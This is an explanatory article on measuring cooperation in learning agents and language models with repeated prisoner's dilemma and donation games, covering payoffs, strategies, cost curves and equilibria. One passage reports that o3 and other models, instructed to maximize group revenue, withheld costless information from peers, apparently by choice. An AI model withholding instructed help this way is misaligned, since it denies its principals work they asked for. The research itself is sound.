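# Measuring cooperation in learning agents with repeated games in which cooperating has a cost

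## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the agents that learn to play it

Researchers who want to measure cooperation in a learning agent often have it play a repeated game. Two players meet for many rounds, and in every round each can cooperate by giving up something so that the other player gains more. The researchers count how often the agent cooperates, then change how much it must give up, its partner or the length of the game, and count again. The method grew out of experiments on people in the 1950s and computer tournaments around 1980, and AI researchers now use it on programs that range from a table of ten numbers to a large language model. Almost all of this work builds on the prisoner's dilemma.

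### The game in one round and in many

Two players choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each earns the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. The usual numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give a player these payoffs:

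| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| Player defects | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

A player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if its partner cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if its partner defects. Defecting is better either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this conclusion. Yet two players who both defect earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. A social dilemma is a situation like this, in which each player gains by not cooperating although all do better if all cooperate.

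A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can earn more by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Many authors also require that 2R > T + S, so that two players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With the usual payoffs, taking turns averages 2.5 points a round for each player, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

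Repetition changes the calculation because a player can respond to what its partner did before. If a partner cooperates until the player defects and then defects for good, defecting earns the player 5 points instead of 3 in that round, but at most 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Whether the defection is worthwhile depends on how long the game is likely to last, which researchers express as the continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that another follows. (Some papers give the stopping probability, 1 − δ, instead.) If δ is high enough for the payoffs in use, cooperation can be an equilibrium. Always defecting remains an equilibrium too, because neither player gains by cooperating with a partner who always defects.

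The first players of the game did not follow the one-round prediction. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash commented on a draft of their report that this was no evidence about what would be rational in a single round. In the same comments he described the unforgiving partner from the last paragraph and noted that a fixed chance of the game ending after each round has the same effect as discounting future payoffs at a fixed rate.

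### What a learning agent is

A learning agent gets its way of playing from experience, where an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote down. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error on a numerical signal. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, set out the standard terms. The reward is the number that the agent receives after an action, which in the dilemma is the payoff of the round. The policy is the agent's rule for acting, and it gives a probability to each action in each situation that the agent can tell apart. The return adds up the rewards from the present onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

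r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. With γ = 0.75, receiving 3 points a round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12, and receiving 1 point a round forever is worth 4. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. Nash's remark explains why γ and δ look so alike in the formulas. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, a payoff three rounds away has an expected value of δ³ times its size.

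The simplest learner of this kind keeps a table. If it remembers only the previous round, it can tell five situations apart, namely the start of the game and the four possible outcomes of a round. With two actions in each, the table has ten entries, and each entry is an estimate of the return that follows from taking that action there. The method known as Q-learning updates one entry after every round:

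Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here, s is the situation, a the action taken, r the reward and s′ the new situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ the agent can take next, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The agent mostly picks the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes tries the other to find out what reward it brings.

A table cannot hold long histories, so later agents replace it with a neural network that takes the record of play as input. *Opponent Modeling and Value of Information in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, compares a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, with several versions of the transformer, the architecture behind language models. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) train sequence models whose weights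 change only between games. During a game of 100 rounds, the agent adapts through in-context learning, which means that it works out from the moves so far what kind of partner it has and adjusts its play.

A language model that plays through its prompt also adapts only in this second way. Its weights don't change during the game, so it can learn about its partner only from the text of earlier rounds. But its training text includes a large published literature on this game, so some of what looks like learning to cooperate may be recall.

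### Strategies as five probabilities

A strategy for a repeated game has to prescribe a choice after every possible history. After ten rounds there are already 4¹⁰, or just over a million, histories, and researchers therefore often study strategies with a short memory. A memory-one strategy looks only at the last round. Five probabilities describe it completely:

(p₀; p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD)

p₀ is the probability of cooperating in the first round. The other four numbers are the probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move written first. For example, p_CD applies after the player cooperated and its partner defected, and p_DC applies after the player defected and its partner cooperated.

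The table gives the best-known strategies in this form. The last two columns show how often each one cooperates, calculated assuming nobody makes a mistake, against a copy of itself and over 100 rounds against a partner who always defects.

| Strategy | Five probabilities | Cooperation rate against a copy | Cooperation rate against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
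| Always defect | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1; 1, q, 1, q) | 1.00 | 0.34 if q = 1/3 |
| Grim trigger | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. The generous version does the same, except that it cooperates after a defection with a small probability q. Grim trigger, Nash's unforgiving strategy, cooperates after a round only if both players cooperated in it. It needs to remember only the last round, because once it has defected, no later round can end in mutual cooperation and it keeps defecting. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0.

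Five of the six strategies cooperate in every round with a copy of themselves, but they respond differently if one player defects once by mistake. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round, while two grim trigger players end up defecting permanently and earn 1 point per round. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect in the round after the mistake, and the low payoff makes both return to cooperating in the following round.

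Considering only memory-one strategies is less restrictive than it seems. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) relies on Press and Dyson's proof that a memory-one player's long-run payoff against any partner, however long the partner's memory, equals what the player would earn against some memory-one partner. The proof assumes that the player under study is memory-one, but a language model that reads the whole history of the game may not be.

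### From tournaments to language models

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made these strategies famous. In 1979 he invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament, which he described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Fourteen programs entered, and each played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Two programs that always cooperated would each score 600 points in a match, and two that always defected would each score 200. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504. Axelrod then ran a second tournament with 63 programs. Entrants knew the results of the first tournament but not how long the matches would be, and tit-for-tat won again. He concluded that a player does well by being nice (never the first to defect), retaliating, forgiving and being easy to understand.

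This conclusion may not generalize. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, and that it comes last in the first tournament when the programs are ranked by matches won. They also split the programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners play a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, and another entry won 30%.

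The original Fortran code for the entries in Axelrod's second tournament survives. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. When they enlarged the field to 272 strategies, strategies that researchers had trained by automated search took eleven of the first thirteen places, and the best entry from Axelrod's tournament came sixteenth. Tit-for-tat does well against the strategies that Axelrod happened to collect, many of which had been built to cooperate with it.

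Researchers began testing learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the 1990s. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) trained Q-learners against tit-for-tat and then against each other. They learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had more difficulty against other Q-learners.

Researchers now give language models the same test in several forms. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), open models play 100 rounds with the actions labelled blue and yellow, so that the prompt does not reveal the game. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models write a complete strategy in words, which is then converted into a Python program.

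Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, estimate the five probabilities directly. They gave models from 2024 and 2025 the usual payoffs and neutral labels, and asked each model fifty times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four outcomes. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Four always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. After defecting against a partner who had cooperated, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated 50 times, Llama 3.3 49 times, GPT-5 27 times and Gemini once, while GPT-4o, which was playing grim trigger, never did.

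### Three things that people call cooperation

When researchers report that an agent cooperates, they may mean an act, an outcome or a disposition.

A player cooperates by choosing C, which lowers its own payoff for the round and raises its partner's. With the usual payoffs, a player who cooperates earns 2 points less than it would by defecting if its partner cooperates, and 1 point less if its partner defects. In the donation game, a version of the dilemma with one fixed cost and one fixed benefit, the difference is the same in both cases.

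The outcome is what the two players achieve together. Mutual cooperation earns them a combined 6 points a round, one-sided cooperation 5 and mutual defection 2. An agent can cooperate without achieving mutual cooperation, as always cooperate does against always defect. The same rate of cooperation can also lead to different outcomes. Two tit-for-tat players who keep retaliating in turn each cooperate half the time, as do two players who choose by coin toss, but the tit-for-tat players average 2.5 points each per round and the coin-tossers 2.25.

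The disposition is an agent's tendency, across partners and situations, to give up some of its own payoff to cooperate. Most people care about this when they ask whether an AI system is cooperative, but it is the hardest of the three to observe. When grim trigger plays always cooperate, both cooperate in every round, so their records are identical. A selfish player that cooperated only because it expected its partner to retaliate would leave the same record.

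The usual measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent takes the cooperative action. This measures the agent's acts. Measuring outcomes also requires the partner's moves in each round. The rate doesn't isolate the agent's disposition, because it also depends on the partner. Knight and colleagues list three rates for tit-for-tat, which followed the same rule each time. It cooperated in 92% of its moves among Axelrod's original entries, in 89% when a second group of strategies joined them, and in 73% in an earlier tournament with only the second group.

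A language model's cooperation rate doesn't show how it would respond to a defection. Pal and colleagues also let their five models play one another in games of at least ten rounds, and every model cooperated in every round. GPT-4o and Llama therefore had the same cooperation rate of 100%, even though, when asked about a defection, GPT-4o never went back to cooperating and Llama sometimes did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls language models "surprisingly cooperative" in this game, and then describes GPT-4 as defecting permanently after its partner defects once. Both can be true of the same model, because a model that responds this way can still cooperate in every round if its partners never defect.

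Experimenters can remove part of the ambiguity by choosing the partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) pairs its models with fixed programs from the game theory literature, so a difference between two models' cooperation rates cannot come from one having met a more cooperative opponent. The difference can still come from how much a player gives up by cooperating, which the usual payoffs fix at a single value.

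## Setting the cost of cooperating

With the usual payoffs, a player who cooperates gives up 2 points if its partner cooperates and 1 point if its partner defects. A player who expects its partner to cooperate with probability x therefore expects to give up 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x points by cooperating. Two agents with the same cooperation rate may have expected to give up different numbers of points, because they differed in how likely they thought their partners were to cooperate.

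*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* calls T − R greed, the gain from exploiting a partner who cooperates, and P − S fear, the loss from cooperating, rather than defecting, when the partner defects. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires at least one of the two to be positive for a game to count as a social dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma both are positive, and an experimenter who wants the cost of cooperating to be the same whatever the partner does has to make them equal.

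### The donation game

In the donation game, a player cooperates by paying c so that its partner receives b, where b is greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. A player's payoff is whatever its partner gives it minus whatever it pays:

- T = b, because a lone defector receives the benefit and pays nothing.
- R = b − c, because each cooperator receives the benefit and pays the cost.
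- P = 0, because nobody gives anything.
- S = −c, because a lone cooperator pays and receives nothing.

Subtracting gives T − R = b − (b − c) = c and P − S = 0 − (−c) = c. Cooperating costs c whatever the partner does, so the cost no longer depends on what the player expects the partner to do. A partner's cooperation is also worth b whether the player cooperates (R − S) or defects (T − P), whereas with the usual payoffs it is worth 3 to a cooperator and 4 to a defector.

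One can tell whether a published set of payoffs is a donation game by checking whether R + P = T + S, a condition that *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) calls equal gains from switching. The usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) don't meet this condition, because R + P is 4 and T + S is 5. Lowering T to 4 makes the sums equal, with c = T − R = 1 and b = T − P = 3. The resulting payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are the donation payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1 with one point added to each.

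Adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change greed, fear or the equilibria, but it can change how people play. Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025), in *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, subtracted constants from the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma so that some of them became losses. In one experiment, 603 people each made a single hypothetical choice. Only 39% cooperated when the sucker's payoff was the only loss or the temptation was the only gain, compared with 66% in the other conditions. In both cases, defecting offered a way to avoid a loss. The effect was much weaker in repeated games for money, and it did not appear in one of three laboratory experiments. Still, the sucker's payoff is the only loss in the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, so it is safer to add a constant that keeps every payoff at zero or above.

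### Raising the cost or lowering the benefit

An experimenter can make cooperation harder by raising c or by lowering b. Only raising c changes what a player gives up in the round, because b cancels out of both T − R and P − S. But both changes shrink b − c, which is how much more each player earns when both cooperate than when both defect. Four donation games show how to separate the two effects:

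| Game | Sacrifice (c) | Gain from mutual cooperation (b − c) | c/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 3, c = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| b = 3, c = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| b = 2, c = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| b = 4, c = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

If an agent cooperates less when c rises from 1 to 2 at b = 3, it may be responding to the higher cost or to the smaller gain, b − c. Also raising b to 4 keeps the gain at 2, so any remaining drop comes from the cost. Lowering b from 3 to 2 at c = 1 changes the gain while keeping the cost constant. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) uses this second method, fixing T − R and P − S at 1 and changing only R − P.

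Raising c, the cost of cooperating, measures how many points an agent will give up, while lowering b, the benefit to its partner, measures how far its choice depends on what the partner gains. In a single round, a player who wants only its own points defects regardless of b, so a response to b suggests some concern for the partner or for the joint total. In a repeated game the same response may be selfish, because b is also what the player can expect to receive from a partner who keeps cooperating.

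Experiments with people suggest that the gain from mutual cooperation matters at least as reliably as the cost of cooperating. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, built eight games in which temptation, risk (which others call fear) and the gain from mutual cooperation varied independently, each measured as a proportion. When students played all eight games, raising the temptation cut average cooperation from about 41% to 33%, and a larger gain from mutual cooperation raised it. When 1,609 other people played one game each, only the gain had a significant effect. Cooperation averaged about 59% in the four games with the larger gain and 52% in the rest. Risk had no significant effect in either experiment. Temptation may have mattered only to the students because people who play several games in a row can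 compare the costs. A language model given one cost per conversation is like the people who played once.

### Costs in groups

In a public goods game, n players each decide whether to put one unit into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) states the usual condition that r lies between 1 and n. Each contributed unit returns r/n to every player, including the giver, so the giver's net cost is 1 − r/n.

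With three players and r = 1.8, for example, a contributor gets back 0.6 of each unit and loses 0.4, while the other two players gain 1.2 between them. The two-player game is a donation game. If r = 1.5, each unit contributed costs the giver 0.25 and gives the partner 0.75, so contributing four units costs the giver 1 and gives the partner 3.

Raising r lowers the cost of cooperating and increases the benefit, so an experiment that varies only r cannot show which of the two an agent responds to. Adding players at a fixed r also raises the cost. At r = 1.8, contributing a unit has a net cost of 0.4 in a group of three and 0.64 in a group of five. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-player donation game that avoids this problem because the donor gives up a fixed amount c and each of the other two players receives b.

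The difference between what cooperators and defectors earn is not the cost of cooperating either. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when N players all play the donation game with one another, cooperators earn less than defectors by c + b/(N − 1) per game on average. With ten players, b = 3 and c = 1, the gap is 1.33. It is larger than c because a cooperator cannot play against itself and so meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating still gives up only 1 point per game.

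The volunteer's dilemma looks similar but measures something else. Every player receives B if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer loses c. In the two-player version with B = 3 and c = 1, a volunteer always earns 2, while a player who doesn't volunteer earns 3 if the other does and 0 otherwise. The game therefore has greed (3 − 2 = 1) but no fear, because a lone volunteer earns 2 points more than it would if neither player volunteered. A selfish player should volunteer whenever it thinks the other player is less than 2/3 likely to volunteer.

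In the symmetric equilibrium of a single round, each player volunteers with probability 1 − c/B. If B stays at 3 and the cost rises from 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, selfish players volunteer 83%, 67%, 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. On a graph, they would look like generous agents who become less willing to help as the cost rises. The same problem arises in the snowdrift game. *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* gives the usual story, in which two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift and each would rather shovel alone than stay there. Cooperation rates from games like these should not go on the same graph as rates from the donation game.

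### The cost curve and the switch point

The rest of the calculations use a donation game with b = 3 and a continuation probability of 0.75, which makes the average game four rounds long. The cost c is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5, with c = 0 and c = 3 included in the table as controls. The table adds 3 points to every payoff so that none is negative.

| Cost c | c/b | Defects alone (T) | Both cooperate (R) | Both defect (P) | Cooperates alone (S) |
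|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 (control) | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A cost curve plots the cooperation rate against c/b. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game*, prefer this ratio to the older b/c because it stays between 0 and 1 and rises steadily as the dilemma gets harder. It is also defined at zero cost, unlike b/c.

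In theory, the ratio c/b describes the donation game completely. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) rescales payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Two numbers then describe any symmetric dilemma with two choices: how far T is above 1 and how far S is from 0. In a donation game, T is above 1 and S is below 0 by the same amount, c/(b − c), which depends only on c/b. Actual agents may also respond to the size of the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in LLM agents after multiplying every payoff by the same factor.

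The switch point is the highest cost at which an agent still mostly cooperates, with the benefit held fixed. The natural threshold for "mostly" is half of all decisions. Suppose an agent cooperates in 95%, 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of its decisions at the five costs. Its switch point is 1.5, or half the benefit. The curve crosses 50% somewhere between 1.5 and 2. Linear interpolation puts the crossing at 1.75, but locating it properly would require testing more costs in that range. If the agent still cooperates in most decisions at 2.5, the highest cost tested, the experiment shows only that its switch point is at least 2.5.

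The partner and the continuation probability have to stay the same at every cost, or the curve will reflect their effects as well as the effect of cost. Rounds within a game aren't independent observations, because one early defection can change every later move. Twenty games of ten rounds therefore give far less information about the switch point than 200 separate games would.

We would expect a falling curve from an agent that weighs the cost of cooperating, but an average curve can hide large differences between individuals. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) let people choose how much to cooperate and found that their choices clustered at nothing, half and the maximum at every benefit-to-cost ratio. As the benefit rose relative to the cost, fewer people gave nothing and more gave the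 maximum, but a substantial group gave half at every ratio. The average over such a population changes smoothly even if most people in it either switch abruptly or don't change at all, so the graph should also show the curves of individual agents or separate runs.

A flat curve near 100% may come from an agent that cooperates whatever the cost, one that would stop cooperating only at a higher cost than those tested, or one that ignores the payoffs. A flat curve near 50% may mean that the agent is choosing at random.

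Some curves fall and then rise again. If the rise persists when the experimenter repeats the games, the agent may be switching strategies as the cost changes, or reacting to particular numbers in the prompt. A single switch point is misleading in that case. For example, an agent that cooperates in 90%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 20% of decisions as the cost rises has a switch point of 2, although it mostly defects at costs of 1 and 1.5.

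### What counts as a cost to the agent

During training, the cost directly affects the agent's policy. In the Q-learning update, cooperating instead of defecting lowers the reward r by c, which leaves the Q-table entry for cooperating αc lower than it would be if cooperating were free. With a learning rate α of 0.1, each act of cooperation lowers the entry by 0.1 for a cost of 1 and by 0.25 for a cost of 2.5, relative to free cooperation. Unless higher rewards later make up for these reductions, the agent learns to defect. It doesn't need an instruction to value the reward, because the training method selects actions that bring more of it.

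Adding a constant to the payoffs can change how an agent learns. If the agent's table of value estimates starts at zero and every payoff is positive, the first action it tries will have a higher estimate than the one it has not tried, so it may repeat that action for a long time. Experimenters can prevent this by having the agent explore more at the start or by starting the table at higher values.

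A language model that reads the payoffs in its prompt is not updated by them, and it cannot spend the points it wins. The payoffs affect its choices only through what it learned earlier about responding to such text. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work in which people and learning algorithms responded to the reward from cooperating, while language models cooperated at high rates that hardly changed with it. This may mean that the models would cooperate even if they had to give up many points, or that the points had no value to them.

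An experimenter can make the points matter more to a model by telling it to pursue them. When Pal and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to maximize their own points, the models switched to defecting almost always. They evidently could treat the points as a cost, but had given them less weight without the instruction. However, the cooperation rate then measures how well a model pursues a goal somebody else set, rather than what it does by default, when the points may not matter to it. Running both versions gives two curves, and the distance between them measures the instruction's effect.

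Agents can also misread the payoffs. Gächter and colleagues required participants to correctly answer eight questions about each game's payoffs before they could choose. An experimenter can ask a language model the same questions in a separate conversation, so that the answers do not influence its play.

### Controls at zero cost and zero gain

At c = 0, a player's choice has no effect on its own payoff for the round. With the payoffs in the table, it earns 6 if its partner cooperates and 3 if its partner defects. Even slight concern for the partner, or slight hope that the partner will reciprocate, is a reason to cooperate. Because cooperating costs it nothing, an agent that defects here may have misunderstood the game, prefer one of the labels, or be trying to finish ahead of its partner.

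Language models sometimes withhold help even when giving it costs them nothing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated workplace for 20 rounds. Each copy needed pieces of information that other copies held. Sending a piece cost nothing, the sender kept the information, and every copy was instructed to maximize the whole group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked for the information it needed, answered requests and submitted its tasks. The weaker o3-mini reached 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%.

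Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out whether the models were unable or unwilling to cooperate. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the program's output, so it could do the work. When the system sent every request and o3 decided whether to answer, o3 reached 15%. The evidence of unwillingness is less clear for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests when the copies wrote them but reached only 17% of the program's output when the system sent them. The number of requests may have been part of its problem. Paying senders a small bonus for each truthful answer improved the results of the models that had been withholding information, so stated rewards influence some models.

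At c = b, cooperating moves 3 points from one player to the other without changing the total. Two players who both cooperate earn 3 each, the same as two who both defect, so the game is no longer a social dilemma. An agent that values its partner's points less than its own has no reason to cooperate in a single round. If an agent cooperates as often here as at c = 1, it is probably not responding to the payoffs, although it could be exceptionally generous. Raising c to 4 helps distinguish these explanations, because each act of cooperation then reduces the total by a point, and even an agent that values its partner's points as highly as its own should defect.

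## Choosing how long the game lasts and working out which outcomes are stable

In a repeated donation game, the highest cost a selfish player should accept depends on the continuation probability δ and on its partner's strategy. A game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so when δ = 0.75, each round is followed by three more on average.

### The highest cost each strategy can support

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates earns b − c in every round, which adds up to an expected (b − c)/(1 − δ). A player who defects in the first round earns b once and nothing afterwards, because the partner never cooperates again. Cooperating is at least as good if

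(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and δ = 0.75, cooperating earns 8 points at a cost of c = 1, 4 points at c = 2, and 2 points at c = 2.5. Defecting earns 3 points in all three cases. The two earn the same when c = δb = 2.25. Waiting until a later round to defect doesn't help, because the player faces the same comparison in every round.

The condition for tit-for-tat is the same. Each time the player cooperates, it loses c now and receives b in the next round if there is one, so cooperating is worthwhile if δb ≥ c. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates with probability q even after a defection, so cooperating gains the player an expected (1 − q)b in the next round instead of b. With q = 1/3, the highest c at which cooperating is worthwhile falls to 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

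Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection less than tit-for-tat does. If one of two players using it departs from the strategy by defecting in one round, that player earns b instead of b − c. Both then defect for one round, earning nothing, and return to cooperating. The defector gains c now and loses b − c in the next round, so cooperating earns at least as much as defecting only if δ ≥ c/(b − c).

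| Partner's strategy | Lowest δ at which cooperating pays | Highest cost at b = 3, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | c/b | 2.25 |
| Tit-for-tat | c/b | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 3c/2b | 1.50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | c/(b − c) | 1.29 |
| Always cooperate | none | 0 |

Because of these limits, an agent's switch point depends partly on the other player's strategy. A selfish agent that always finds its best reply, tested at the five costs of the running example, will have a switch point of 2 against tit-for-tat and 1 against win-stay, lose-shift.

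At a cost of 2.5, no equilibrium includes any cooperation, not even turn-taking. A player who cooperates has to wait at least one round for its partner to reciprocate, and a benefit of 3 that arrives with probability 0.75 is worth only 2.25.

Some of these equilibria rest on threats that a selfish player would not carry out. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply after every possible history, including histories that never occur if both follow the equilibrium. Tit-for-tat does not meet this condition. If the partner defects once at c = 1, retaliating starts a cycle in which the two take turns defecting, and the retaliator earns 5.14 points instead of the 8 it would earn by ignoring the defection and restoring mutual cooperation. Grim trigger does meet the condition, because a player whose partner will defect forever can do no better than defect too.

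### Many equilibria, and what they mean for a measurement

Below the limit of 2.25, mutual grim trigger and mutual defection are both equilibria, and there are many others between these extremes. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a general form of the folk theorem, which describes the payoffs such equilibria can reach, in 1986. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) states the theorem for the prisoner's dilemma, where sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible and individually rational payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the four outcomes produces them, and individually rational if each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself, which is zero in the donation game.

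These equilibria can be very unequal. Suppose that at c = 1 one player cooperates in every round and the other in every second round, and each threatens to defect forever if the other departs from this pattern. The player who always cooperates averages 0.5 points a round and the other averages 2.5. Once δ reaches about 0.77, neither can gain by breaking the pattern, so two selfish players can have cooperation rates of 100% and 50%.

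When cooperation and defection are both equilibria, a cooperation rate cannot show that an agent is irrational. At c = 1, an agent may defect because it expects its partner to defect, and a selfish agent may cooperate. Cooperation at c = 2.5 is more informative, because a selfish player who understands the game and its length would not cooperate there. An agent that does may care about its partner's points, have misread the payoffs, or expect the game to last longer than the stated δ implies. For this reason, an experiment should include at least one cost above the limit.

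### How confident a player needs to be in its partner

The equilibrium condition assumes that the player knows its partner will cooperate. Suppose instead that the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. A player who chooses grim trigger itself expects to earn

p(b − c)/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)c,

because a partner who always defects costs it c in the first round and nothing after that. A player who always defects expects pb. The two are equal when p is

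p* = c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)).

The basin of attraction of always defect is the smallest probability of meeting a grim trigger player at which a player does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting. Cooperating in the first round loses the player c whatever its partner does. If the partner is a grim trigger player, the player then gains b − c in each of the δ/(1 − δ) expected later rounds. At c = 1, the player gives up 1 point for a chance to gain 2 points in each of 3 expected later rounds, or 6 points in total, so the probability must be at least 1/6.

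| Cost c | Lowest δ for mutual cooperation (c/b) | Basin of always defect (p*) at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | No cooperative equilibrium |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at costs of 1.5 and 2, but the player needs to be twice as confident in its partner at the higher cost. Economists call cooperation risk dominant if it is the better choice when the partner is equally likely to be either type, which means p* is below 0.5. In this example, cooperation is risk dominant at costs below 1.8.

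Tit-for-tat has the same p* as grim trigger because it also loses c only once against a partner who always defects. Win-stay, lose-shift loses c every second round against such a partner. Its p* against always defect is c/(δ(b − c)), which is four times that of grim trigger at δ = 0.75. At c = 1, a player would need to believe there is at least a 0.67 probability that its partner uses win-stay, lose-shift to choose it over always defect.

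 Always defect also does better against win-stay, lose-shift than against grim trigger, because it earns b in every second round instead of only once.

### How well the theory predicts what people do

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. In each experiment, people played many repeated games, with a new partner for each game. The table shows the share who cooperated in the first round of a game.

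| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The equilibrium condition predicts fairly well when experienced people will defect, but not when they will cooperate. About half still defected in games where cooperation was an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette had reached the same conclusion in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), from an experiment with 266 students in which cooperation sometimes stayed low even after dozens of games.

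One reason is that the condition doesn't include the sucker's payoff. In one of the pooled experiments, with δ = 0.75, a player who cooperated alone lost eight times as much as each player gained from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, but p* was 0.8, and very few people cooperated.

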